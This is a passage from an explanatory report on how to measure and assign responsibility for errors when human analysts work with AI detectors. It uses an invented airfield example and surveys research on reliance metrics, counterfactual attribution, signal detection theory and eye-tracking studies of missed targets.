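The airfield error involved one exchange between software and analyst, but longer cases involve many. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommends treatments, which the clinician can override. In one case where the treatment failed, it would have had an 82 percent chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10.

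The simple test would assign that whole effect to the clinician's decision. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead divided the effect by how it would have reached the outcome. About 54 percent came from the change in the patient's condition, and the other 46 percent from how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's later recommendations, they suggest the clinician should receive 73.5 percent of the blame for the decision.

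In the same simulation, the part of the effect that passed through the clinician's later actions shrank as the clinician trusted the AI more, and vanished when the clinician never overrode it. An analyst who accepts every box could likewise seem to contribute nothing, because the software determines everything the analyst does. Only a comparison with someone who would have checked reveals the analyst's contribution. The figures also depend on assumptions about chance events that often do not hold in practice, as the paper acknowledges.

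### Avoidable and inevitable errors

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a framework for attributing responsibility when people work with AI. In their main example, the AI decides a case when it is confident and otherwise flags it for a human. They compare each error with what would have happened if a human had decided every case. An error is avoidable if the human would have got the case right, and inevitable if the human would have made the same error.

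The paper divides inevitable errors into flagged cases, where it holds the human responsible, and unflagged cases, where it holds the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism responsible. It also holds the AI and the designer responsible for avoidable errors. The conclusion does not quite match this account, because it applies the flagged and unflagged labels to avoidable errors instead.

Qi and colleagues tested the framework on chest X-rays, with a weaker neural network as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The combined system made 73 avoidable errors, 83 unflagged inevitable errors and 2 flagged inevitable ones. Under the framework, the AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, although asking the simulated doctor would have prevented only 73. Qi and colleagues accept this result because they apply a standard of conduct under which an AI should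 always consider the possible benefit of asking for help. That standard is defensible, but it means that the 156 does not measure causal contribution.

The framework also fits the airfield error badly. B's first note suggests that B would have reported the count correctly, or at least cautiously, without the software. The error therefore looks avoidable, and the framework assigns it to the AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism. But B had already examined the image, so a request for human review would have added nothing. The definitions have no separate category for a human who reviews a case and is misled by the AI's answer. The X-ray test did not examine this possibility with people, because it used a neural network in place of the doctor.

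Qi and colleagues argue that Shapley shares may assign more blame to an agent who contributes more to a task, and that the shares reflect actual probabilities instead of the standard an AI ought to meet. The first criticism is serious if the shares compare an analyst's work with doing nothing, because an analyst who handles more images will be involved in more errors. It largely disappears if they compare the analyst with a competent colleague who has the same workload. The reference behaviour used in the comparison can also express the standard expected of the AI, which answers much of the second criticism.

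### Whether "the AI" can be responsible

A detector can help cause an error, as its false boxes helped produce the wrong count. It makes much less sense to hold the detector answerable for the error, because it cannot explain why it accepted a risk, compensate anyone or decide to be more careful. Qi and colleagues' requirement that an AI consider asking for help is really a requirement on the people who design, test and approve it.

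Naming "the AI" alongside the designer of the flagging mechanism helps separate a poor model from a poor threshold. But people chose both, so a finding against the AI should lead to whoever trained the model, accepted its test results or put it into use. Otherwise, part of the responsibility falls on a system that cannot bear it.

In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated the AI as more of a cause than the human (73 against 60 on average) but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62). The ratings varied widely between scenarios. They describe how people judge and don't establish that software can be held accountable. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that tracing contributions cannot by itself determine who is responsible for harm, because that also requires a judgement about people's duties.

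### How the reference behaviour decides the answer

Every method above compares what happened with something else, and the choice of comparison can reverse the result. The table below uses the same airfield error, with its actual probability of 0.40, but varies the reference behaviour. The first row repeats the earlier calculation, and the other rows apply different standards, with probabilities that are also invented.

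| Reference for the model | Reference for the analyst | Error with both at reference | Only the model actual | Only the analyst actual | Model's share | Analyst's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly set | Careful analyst | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Correctly set | Typical colleague | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.315 | 0.035 |
| Best model on sale | Careful analyst | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.045 | 0.275 |

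The actual error is the same from row to row. In the second row, the typical colleague also tends to accept the boxes, so B looks nearly blameless and the model is assigned 90 percent of the increase. In the third row, the best model on sale makes almost the same mistake as the agency's own, so the analyst is assigned 86 percent.

This problem is well known to researchers who explain the predictions of machine learning models, who use the Shapley value to divide a prediction among its inputs and call the reference a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different results. In their view, this makes it meaningless to justify the method as the only one with certain good properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the milder position that different baselines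 suit different questions. The mistake is to leave the baseline unstated or to present the result as the only correct one.

That rule is also better for intelligence reviews, because their users have different questions. An official deciding whether to keep the software needs to compare the case with and without it, as in the launcher example. An engineer looking for repairs needs to know what an achievable improvement would change, even if nobody had thought of it in May 2026. A reviewer judging Analyst B should compare B with a competent analyst who has the same image, time and instructions. A typical colleague is a poor standard if the whole office habitually accepts boxes, because the comparison then hides the habit.

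The reviewer should choose the reference before calculating the shares and explain the choice. If another reasonable choice would reverse the finding, the report should include both results.

Hindsight can also influence the choice. A threshold of 0.70 would have removed both false boxes at the airfield, but that doesn't show it is the correct setting, because a high enough threshold would remove almost any false alarm. A threshold of 0.70 would also hide every real bomber that scores between 0.60 and 0.70. The reviewer should check its effect on other images before using it as the reference.

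## Measuring each component's part over many cases

Analyst B saw the boxes, so nobody can observe what B would have reported without them. An agency can still measure how often such boxes mislead analysts like B. If it shows the boxes on a random half of a large set of images, the two halves will be equally difficult on average. A clear difference between their error rates is then probably due to the boxes.

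### What the experiment has to record

For each image, the analyst records a first judgement, sees the software's advice and records a final judgement. The agency compares all three with the ground truth. On a random share of the images, it gives no advice but still asks the analyst to look again, because people correct some mistakes on a second look and those corrections should not be credited to the software.

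Random assignment measures the net effect of the software's advice on errors. Suppose analysts make 200 errors in 1,000 images without advice and 140 with it. That is 60 fewer errors, but the software may have corrected 60 and caused none, or corrected 90 and caused 30. The agency can distinguish these cases only by using the analysts' first judgements.

### A thousand cases

The cases below are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tile holds a launcher. Analysts keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it.

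| Who is right at first | Cases | What the analyst does | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 700 | Keeps the right answer | 0 |
| Only the analyst | 100 | Gives way in 30 | 30 |
| Only the AI | 150 | Refuses the advice in 60 | 60 |
| Neither | 50 | Keeps the wrong answer | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 140 |

The analyst alone would have made 200 errors (150 + 50) and the AI alone 150 (100 + 50), so the two together do better than either.

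Over-reliance is giving up a correct judgement for wrong advice. The analyst had 100 chances to do this and did it 30 times, or 30 percent. Under-reliance is keeping a wrong judgement against correct advice, which happened in 60 of 150 cases, or 40 percent. Perfect reliance would remove those 90 errors and leave the other 50, where the analyst and the model gave the same wrong answer. To reduce those 50 errors, the agency needs a better image, a better-trained analyst or a better model.

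Leaving out the analyst's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's advice, can reverse the diagnosis. The AI was wrong in 150 cases, and the final report was wrong in 80 of those (53 percent). The AI was right in the other 850, and the final report was wrong in 60 of those (7 percent). In 50 of the 80 cases, the analyst had already made the same mistake in the first judgement. An agency that hadn't recorded first judgements would conclude that its analysts trust the software far too much.

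*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, calls this a major disadvantage of the older approach, which measures only how people perform with the software's help. Ten of the recent studies it covers (45 percent) use the newer approach, which dates from 2023 and starts from the first judgement. Even with the newer approach, cases where the first judgement and the advice agree provide no information about reliance, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. In the example, that leaves 250 informative cases out of 1,000.

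A reviewer can also apply the rates to a single case that has no record of a first judgement. If the reviewer knows only that the AI and the final report were both wrong, the chance that the advice displaced a correct judgement is 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent, assuming the case resembles those in the experiment.

Counts and other numerical estimates need a different measure, because an analyst can move part of the way towards the advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that only one of the common measures, the "weight of advice", extends to such tasks. This weight is the change in the analyst's estimate divided by the difference between the advice and the first estimate. Analyst B first counted six bombers, then saw eight boxes and reported eight, a weight of (8 − 6) / (8 − 6) = 1. A final count of seven would have given 0.5. The weight measures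 how far the advice moved the analyst, whether or not the advice was right.

### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

Rates of 30 and 40 percent alone don't show an agency what to change. If it urges analysts to accept more advice, they will probably accept more wrong advice too. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish the fault of following the AI too often or too rarely overall from that of following it in the wrong cases.

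Their reliance level, γ, is the share of disagreements in which the final answer is the AI's:

γ = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ first judgement)

In the example, the analyst followed the AI in 30 + 90 = 120 of 250 disagreements, so γ is 48 percent. Guo and colleagues then compare four scores, which here are shares of correct reports:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of always following the AI and always following the analyst.
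- The benchmark, R, is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each source is right in such cases, and picks the more promising one.
- The constrained benchmark, Rᵐ, is the score of the same ideal decision-maker when forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real analyst did.
- B is the real analyst's score.

The most that combining the two sources could add is Δ = R − R₀. Guo and colleagues express both losses as shares of it:

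Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

The result depends on how much the ideal decision-maker can know. At one extreme, it can tell from every image which answer is right. More realistically, its only clue might be the AI's confidence score. Suppose the score was high in 150 of the disagreements, and the AI was right in 120 of those. The score was low in the other 100, and the AI was right in 30 of them.

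| | Image reveals the right answer | Confidence score is the only clue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, R₀ | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Benchmark, R | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Constrained benchmark, Rᵐ | 0.92 | 0.872 |
| Real analyst, B | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reliance loss | 30% | 45% |
| Discrimination loss | 60% | 30% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 10% | 25% |

In both columns the ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 60 percent of disagreements, so an analyst who follows it in 48 percent under-relies on it. But the first column suggests helping analysts recognise bad advice, while the second suggests getting them to accept more of the AI's advice. A report that gives the two losses should also explain the benchmark, as it should explain the reference behaviour in a single-case test.

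Guo and colleagues face this problem because no two texts or images are quite alike. Treating each case's outcome as something the ideal decision-maker could have known makes the benchmark too high, while grouping similar cases and using each group's average makes it too low. Their main results use the high benchmark, and they report that the low one supports the same conclusions.

They measure loss in scores rather than by counting errors because some mistakes matter more than others. Following the AI when it has a 49 percent chance of being right and the analyst has a 51 percent chance lowers the expected score only slightly, but following it when the chances are 5 and 95 percent lowers the score a lot. Scores can also give misses and false alarms different weights.

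The framework changed the interpretation of several earlier experiments. In one by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not clearly improve people's performance, and the researchers suspected that the explanations made people over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so general warnings to trust it less would have achieved little.

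In another experiment, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing by using their judgments as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI together can outperform either alone. An agency that tests a strong detector with novices could make the same mistake.

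Guo and colleagues acknowledge limits to the framework. It assumes a choice between two answers, so it does not fit an analyst who compromises on seven bombers. Discrimination loss can come from analysts misjudging the AI or themselves, and the calculation does not separate the two causes. A remedy for one type of loss will probably affect the other.

### Information that nobody used

Later work asks which information a decision left unused. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) measures how much an ideal decision-maker's score would improve if they had a further piece of information as well as the human's decisions. It uses the Shapley value to credit pieces of information that work in combination. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, define this improvement as the value of a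 signal *V* given the decisions *D*:

Value of *V* given *D* = R(*D* and *V*) − R(*D*)

Suppose *V* is the length of shadows in an image. If the measure is close to zero, either shadow length doesn't help identify decoys or analysts already take it into account. A large value means analysts are missing useful information. The measure also works for a single case, such as one unusually long shadow. In the 2025 paper's online experiment, an AI that supplied more of the information people lacked improved their decisions more. But the measure describes what an ideal user could gain, so it doesn't show that a tired analyst with four hundred images would gain as much.

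For the same reason, an AI's own accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of the AI's signal alone, which standard benchmarks measure, from its value when combined with the human's. If the AI in the worked example, which is right in 850 cases, were replaced with one that is right in 880 but tends to fail where the analyst fails, the analyst and the new AI might both be wrong in 110 cases. Even perfect reliance would then leave 110 errors, compared with 50 before.

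### Sensitivity and criterion

An analyst who reports more launchers after getting a detector may be seeing them better, or may just be readier to report one. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and radar engineers have long used, separates these possibilities. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well someone tells targets from other things. It is the distance between the average evidence from a target and the average evidence from a non-target, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the amount of evidence someone requires before reporting a target. For evidence that follows normal distributions of equal spread:

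d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the share of launchers reported, the false-alarm rate is the share of empty tiles reported as launchers, and z converts a rate into standard deviations. A negative *c* means the analyst reports targets readily.

An analyst working with software should have two criteria for how much evidence is enough to report a target, one for when the software indicates a target and one for when it doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, explain that a rational user requires less evidence in the first case and more in the second, and adjusts more for a better machine. The table shows an invented analyst who sees every tile.

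| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Software draws a box | 93% | 25% | 2.15 | −0.40 |
| Software draws no box | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |

The analyst's sensitivity hardly changes, but the criterion shifts substantially. A reviewer who pooled the last two rows would miss this. If the software puts a box on 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of empty tiles, the pooled hit rate is about 90 percent, the pooled false-alarm rate is about 5 percent, and d′ appears to rise to 2.9. That increase comes from the information in the boxes, since the analyst is no better at reading an image.

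A shift in the criterion is not in itself automation bias. This software is nine times as likely to draw a box on a launcher as on an empty tile, so the analyst should require a ninth as much evidence when there is a box and nine times as much when there isn't. On the scale of *c*, that is a shift of ln 9 / d′, or about 1.04, in each direction. The analyst's criterion shifted by only about 0.6, which suggests too little reliance on the software. This calculation assumes that the analyst and the software err independently. If the same haze misleads both, a box is weaker evidence and the smaller shift may be right.

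### An entropy measure of human responsibility

Douer and Meyer wanted one number for how much a person contributes to a system's output. They use entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has none. If Z is the final action and Y is the machine's classification, then for a system like the one in the worked example the human's responsibility is:

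Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

This is the share of the uncertainty about the analyst's action that remains once the software's recommendation is known. It is 0 if the analyst always follows the recommendation and 1 if the action is unrelated to it.

In the thousand cases, the final report differed from the AI's answer 130 times. The analyst was right not to follow the AI in 70 of these cases and wrong in 60. If half of all answers are "launcher" and the differences are equally common in both directions, H(Z) is 1 bit, H(Z | Y) is 0.56 bits, and the analyst's responsibility is 0.56.

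Douer and Meyer apply the model to weapons that find and classify targets but leave the decision to engage to a person. They conclude that the human share of responsibility is often low even when people perform major functions, so a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading. They use "responsibility" to mean causal contribution, and recognise that the law may hold someone who contributed very little fully responsible.

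The measure has a serious weakness for error attribution because it does not depend on whether the human was right. An analyst would score the same 0.56 whether the 130 departures were all mistakes or all corrections.

It also measures association, which can differ from causal influence. An expert might never look at the software's output but agree with it 99 percent of the time because both are nearly always right. The formula would give this expert a responsibility of only 0.08, although the expert decided every case. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) develops measures that avoid this confusion by quantifying how uncertain an outcome remains after someone deliberately sets the suspected cause. If experimenters set the software's output at random, this expert's reports would stay the same, showing that the software had no influence.

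Douer and Meyer's model also assumes that the system behaves consistently over time and that the human is rational and knows how good the machine is. They advise caution when these assumptions don't hold and call the model an initial step. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) likewise presents its demonstration as a proof of concept and leaves more complex automation to later work.

The original measure averages over many events, so it cannot show who caused a particular one. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) adds measures for a single past interaction. One covers what the human uniquely contributed to the information behind the decision, and another covers how reasonable the human's action was. The second is closer to what a reviewer needs, but it requires a standard of reasonableness, which cannot be derived from entropy.

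Asking analysts how responsible they felt cannot replace measuring their contribution. In the experiments reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people felt more responsible in conditions where the model assigned them a larger part, but their sense of responsibility did not depend mainly on their actual contribution.

### Reliance in a quiz tournament

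Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded first and final judgements in two trivia tournaments, where 23 experienced players, in nine teams, worked with 16 AI agents. On each question that teams answered jointly, the players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. This produced 1,440 decisions.

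The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen agent was right 59.4 percent of the time. The final answers were right in 81.7 percent of cases, slightly more than the 81.2 percent in which the team or either agent had started with the right answer. Gor and colleagues report that teams reached a correct answer in 5.5 percent of cases where neither they nor the agents had it at first. On open questions, discussion can sometimes lead to the right answer even when everyone starts out wrong, which is impossible in the yes-or-no example.

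Under-reliance was 3.9 percent and over-reliance was 1.7 percent. These rates are much lower than the 40 and 30 percent in the worked example, but they depend heavily on which decisions are counted in the denominator.

| Decisions counted | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Team wrong, correct AI answer available | 998 | 3.9% kept the wrong answer |
| Same, team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Same, one agent agreed with the team | 31 | 64.5% |
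| Team right | 666 | 1.7% gave up the right answer |
| Same, neither agent agreed with the team | 62 | 12.9% |

In 820 of the 998 opportunities for under-reliance, the team was unsure of its first answer, and people without a firm view accept advice easily. The 31 decisions in which an agent supported the team's wrong answer accounted for about half of the under-reliance. In 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right, at least one agent agreed with it, so the team had less reason to change its mind. For an analyst with a firm opinion and a single detector that contradicts it, the rates of 16.9 and 12.9 percent are more relevant than the headline rates.

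The exact figures should be read with some caution. The two main groups, decisions where the team was right at first and decisions where it was wrong at first, cannot overlap, yet they add up to 1,664, more than the 1,440 decisions reported. The study also had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the changes may have come from reconsidering alone.

The tournament also tested how well teams decided, before seeing any output, whether to let an agent answer alone. An agency faces this choice when it considers releasing machine-generated reports without review. Players could silence an agent that kept answering wrongly. Eight of the nine teams gained points by doing so, according to estimates of what would have happened otherwise. But they silenced an agent at the best moment in only 9 percent of cases and too late in 73 percent.

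### Shared errors in cancer diagnosis

An agency that consults three analysts needs to know how often all three will make the same mistake. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this among medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital who were learning to recognise lung cancer. In the first of two experiments, they randomly assigned 336 novices to receive AI help during training, diagnosis, both or neither. Each novice then classified the same 30 scans, half malignant. The ground truth was unusually strong because laboratory tests after surgery had confirmed the cancers, and three years of follow-up had shown no significant change in the benign cases. The AI classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

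| AI help | Accuracy | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy of three by majority vote | The same if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 21% | 43% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| Training only | 71.0% | 25% | 33% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 29% | 20% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| Both | 81.3% | 17% | 21% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The rates of misses and false alarms can be calculated from the published accuracy and recall (the share of cancers found). When the novices had AI help during diagnosis only, d′ rose from about 1.0 to 1.4 and *c* moved from −0.3 to 0.2. They had become more accurate but also more reluctant to report cancer, so they missed more of it. Their total errors still fell, so an agency that counted only total errors would have approved the change.

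To measure shared mistakes, He and colleagues counted, for each error, how many of the other 83 people in the group had misclassified the same scan. The average was 47.1 without AI, 41.3 with AI in training, 25.7 with AI during diagnosis and 21.2 with both. Some of this decline reflects greater accuracy, since people who make fewer errors will share fewer. If errors had been independent and every scan equally hard, the four averages would have been about 27, 24, 20 and 16. Without AI, shared errors were therefore about 1.8 times as common as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times with AI in training, 1.3 times with AI during diagnosis and 1.4 times with both.

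People who used the same AI shared fewer errors, partly because they did not simply copy it. The group that had help only during diagnosis departed from the AI's classification in 67 percent of decisions where it was wrong and 23 percent where it was right. These are not rates of over-reliance and under-reliance, because nobody recorded a first judgement.

Training with AI made individuals more accurate, but it widened the gap between a real committee of three and one with independent errors from 5.1 to 6.4 percentage points (last two columns of the table). When analysts learn from the same annotated examples, their agreement may therefore be weaker evidence that they are right. Beaumaster and Schrater found no such effect of shared training among forecasters, so it may depend on the task or on what the training contains.

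The second experiment showed that past use of AI affects unaided work. Novices who had AI help with their first 15 scans got 87.7 percent of the next 15 right without it, compared with 77.8 percent for those who had never had it. They also shared fewer errors. Experienced analysts might react differently, and months of use might weaken skills that half an hour of use improved. Either way, an agency that switches its detector off for a week to measure "the analyst alone" is measuring an analyst the detector has influenced.

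### How many cases are enough

Only cases where the first judgement is right and the advice is wrong provide information about over-reliance. The worked example has 100 such cases in 1,000. A rate of 30 percent from 100 cases has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many cases.

Comparing two groups takes more cases. An agency needs about 290 informative cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a new display reduces over-reliance from 30 to 20 percent. If one image in ten provides an informative case, each group needs about 2,900 images.

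More accurate software leaves fewer informative cases, which widens the margin of error. If the AI is wrong in only 20 of 1,000 cases and the analyst is right in half of those, 10 informative cases remain, and the margin grows to about 28 points. Experimenters can create more of these cases by deliberately inserting wrong advice, but if they insert much of it, the analysts will learn that the software is unreliable and trust it less than they would at work.

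A large number of decisions can also come from only a few people or images. Each group in the cancer experiment made 420 decisions on scans the AI had misclassified, but these covered only five scans. If one of the five looked obviously benign, it affected 84 decisions at once. The 64.5 percent from the quiz tournament is based on 31 decisions by only nine teams, and its margin of error would be about 16 points even if those decisions were independent. If five analysts with moderately different habits each make 20 decisions (a correlation of 0.1 between decisions by the same person), the 100 decisions carry about as much information as 34 independent ones.

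### Rare targets

If one tile in a hundred holds a launcher, 1,000 random tiles contain about ten launchers. An analyst who misses 20 percent of them will miss about two, which is too few errors to estimate the miss rate reliably.

Measuring what a filter misses is even harder. In the earlier launcher example, the detector missed 10 launchers, which were among the 9,700 tiles it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those tiles would contain one launcher on average, and would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none. Finding no launchers in the sample is therefore weak evidence that the filter is safe.

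Researchers usually add targets to the test cases, as He and colleagues did by making half their scans malignant. Some results then don't apply to ordinary work, where targets are rarer. If an analyst finds 80 percent of launchers and raises false alarms on 10 percent of empty tiles, 89 percent of the analyst's launcher reports are correct when half the tiles hold launchers, but only about 7 percent are when one in a hundred does. The hit rate may also be lower in ordinary work, because people miss more of what they rarely see.

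An agency can reduce these problems by using two sets of images. An enriched set provides enough targets to estimate sensitivity, and a realistic set, in which targets are rare, shows where analysts set their criterion in practice. The agency should report reliance separately for tiles with and without targets, because deferring to wrong advice produces a miss on a tile with a launcher and a false alarm on an empty one. When targets are rare, a single combined rate almost entirely reflects the empty tiles.

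### The effect of asking first

Asking analysts for a judgement before they see the algorithm's output makes it possible to measure their reliance on it, but also changes how they work. An analyst who has to enter a count before seeing any boxes must search the whole apron, but may not do so if the boxes are shown at once. Researchers who always ask for the count first cannot observe this.

Guo and colleagues found some evidence of the effect when they reanalysed an experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who predicted first had a lower reliance loss but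 a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first apparently brought people closer to the right overall level of reliance on the AI but didn't help them recognise which of its predictions to follow.

A rate measured this way may therefore understate mis-reliance in offices where the boxes appear immediately. The agency can check this by randomly assigning some images to analysts who see the advice from the start and give only a final judgement. If analysts make 160 errors in 1,000 cases this way, against 140 when they judge first, then asking them to judge first prevents about 20 errors per 1,000 cases. The over-reliance rate of 30 percent would then apply only to offices that ask for a first judgement.

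## Finding out why the analyst erred

Reliance rates measure how often analysts follow bad advice, but they don't explain a particular mistake. Suppose another image of the airfield shows seven bombers, one under camouflage netting at the northern end. The detector draws six boxes. The analyst keeps the image open for 90 seconds and reports six bombers. At least four different errors would produce this record, and each needs a different fix.

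| Error | What happened at the netting | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Never looking | The analyst's eyes never reached the northern end | A routine for covering the whole apron |
| Looking without recognising | The analyst glanced at the netting and took it for rough ground | A sharper image, or training on camouflage |
| Recognising and misjudging | The analyst saw an aircraft and decided it was a decoy | Better reference pictures of decoys |
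| Deferring to the machine | The analyst suspected a bomber but left it out because the software had not marked it | Figures on how often the detector misses aircraft under netting |

Deference to the software can overlap with the other errors, as when an analyst skips the northern end because the software marked nothing there. A reviewer therefore has to establish how far the analyst got in examining the object, and then whether the software contributed to the error.

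### Eye movements and missed nodules

Radiologists studied missed targets long before intelligence agencies had modern detection software. In 1978, Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded the eye movements of clinicians searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, small spots that can indicate cancer. As *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains, this work led researchers to divide misses into three kinds. In a search error, the clinician's eyes never settle on the nodule. In a recognition error, they rest on it briefly and move on. In a decision error, the clinician examines the nodule at length but does not report it.

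*A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the exact rule for classifying a missed nodule. The miss was a search error if the reader's gaze never settled within 2.8 degrees of the nodule, a recognition error if it stayed there for less than 600 milliseconds, and a decision error if it stayed longer. About 30 percent of the errors were search errors, 25 percent recognition errors and 45 percent decision errors, so the reader had looked at the nodule in roughly 70 percent of cases.

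A reviewer cannot assume the same split for other images or other ways of searching them. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* describes relatively few decision errors in lung screening with CT scans, and almost no search errors in one type of colon scan. Researchers have traditionally thought the three errors about equally common, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance* reports that CT readers who moved their eyes across each slice made more search errors (60 percent) than those who fixed on one area and scrolled through the slices (30 percent).

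Telling recognition errors from decision errors is less reliable than telling whether someone looked. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* warns that a single time limit may misclassify errors, because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others. Researchers also use different limits. *What do experts look at and what do experts find* (Wolfe, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tracked 17 radiologists reading 80 mammograms and used a limit of 500 milliseconds. A gaze of 550 milliseconds would count as a decision error in that study but as a recognition error under the 600-millisecond rule. Even a long gaze is only indirect evidence of recognition, since someone can stare at netting for two seconds without recognising anything more than netting.

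Gaze records can still help prevent errors. In one line of chest X-ray research, readers viewed the image a second time with feedback based on where their eyes had lingered, and their performance improved by 16 percent.

### Applying the classification to satellite images

The 2.8-degree rule needs adjusting for satellite images. On a screen 60 centimetres away, 2.8 degrees is about 2.9 centimetres, or 117 pixels if each pixel is a quarter of a millimetre wide. When a screen pixel shows half a metre of ground, the rule implies that an analyst looking straight at one bomber has also looked at everything within 59 metres of it. If the analyst zooms out by a factor of 20, the radius grows to more than a kilometre and may cover the whole apron. A reviewer using the rule would then find almost no search errors. The reviewer would need a smaller radius and a record of which part of the image was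 on the screen at each moment.

Imagery analysts also do much of their thinking while looking away from the image. An analyst might glance at the netting for 300 milliseconds, open last month's picture of the same spot, and conclude from it that the object is a decoy. Under the rule, this would count as a recognition error, even though the analyst had made a considered decision.

Few public studies have tested working imagery analysts. Matzen, Haass and colleagues, in *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General and Domain-Specific Visual Cognition*, tracked the eyes of eight professional analysts of radar imagery, eight other people who regularly worked with such images (mostly radar engineers) and eight novices. Each participant searched 20 pairs of radar images, half of which contained a target, without help from AI and with up to 45 seconds per pair.

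| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Time until first look at the target | Share of fixations near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 74.4% | 9.5 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 38.9% |
| Engineers and similar staff | 70.0% | 14.5 seconds | 3.0 seconds | 25.3% |
| Novices | 56.9% | 22.4 seconds | 5.3 seconds | 17.4% |

The analysts were the fastest group and at least as accurate as the engineers, so a short viewing time is weak evidence of carelessness. They also answered wrongly about a quarter of the time, with no software to mislead them. *Effects of Professional Visual Search Experience on Domain-General Visual Search Tasks* (Stevens Adams, Matzen and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides on the same project, lists scanning, recognition and decision errors among the things to classify but gives no counts, so there are no radar figures to compare with those from the study that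 reported 30, 25 and 45 percent.

Kurland, Gertner and colleagues examined the skill gap between NGA's senior and junior analysts in *Using Cognitive Task Analysis and Eye Tracking to Understand Imagery Analysis*. Neither project measured reliance on an AI detector, so a reviewer has to draw on experiments with radiologists, military cadets and the general public.

### Experiments with wrong advice

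The largest of these experiments, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds, then ten rounds in which they had either 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

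Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answers. The chance peaked at 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

However, switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so the curve shows how easily people changed their minds and only indirectly how biased they were. Participants also had good reason to accept help, because they had answered just 53 percent of the practice rounds correctly, little better than guessing.

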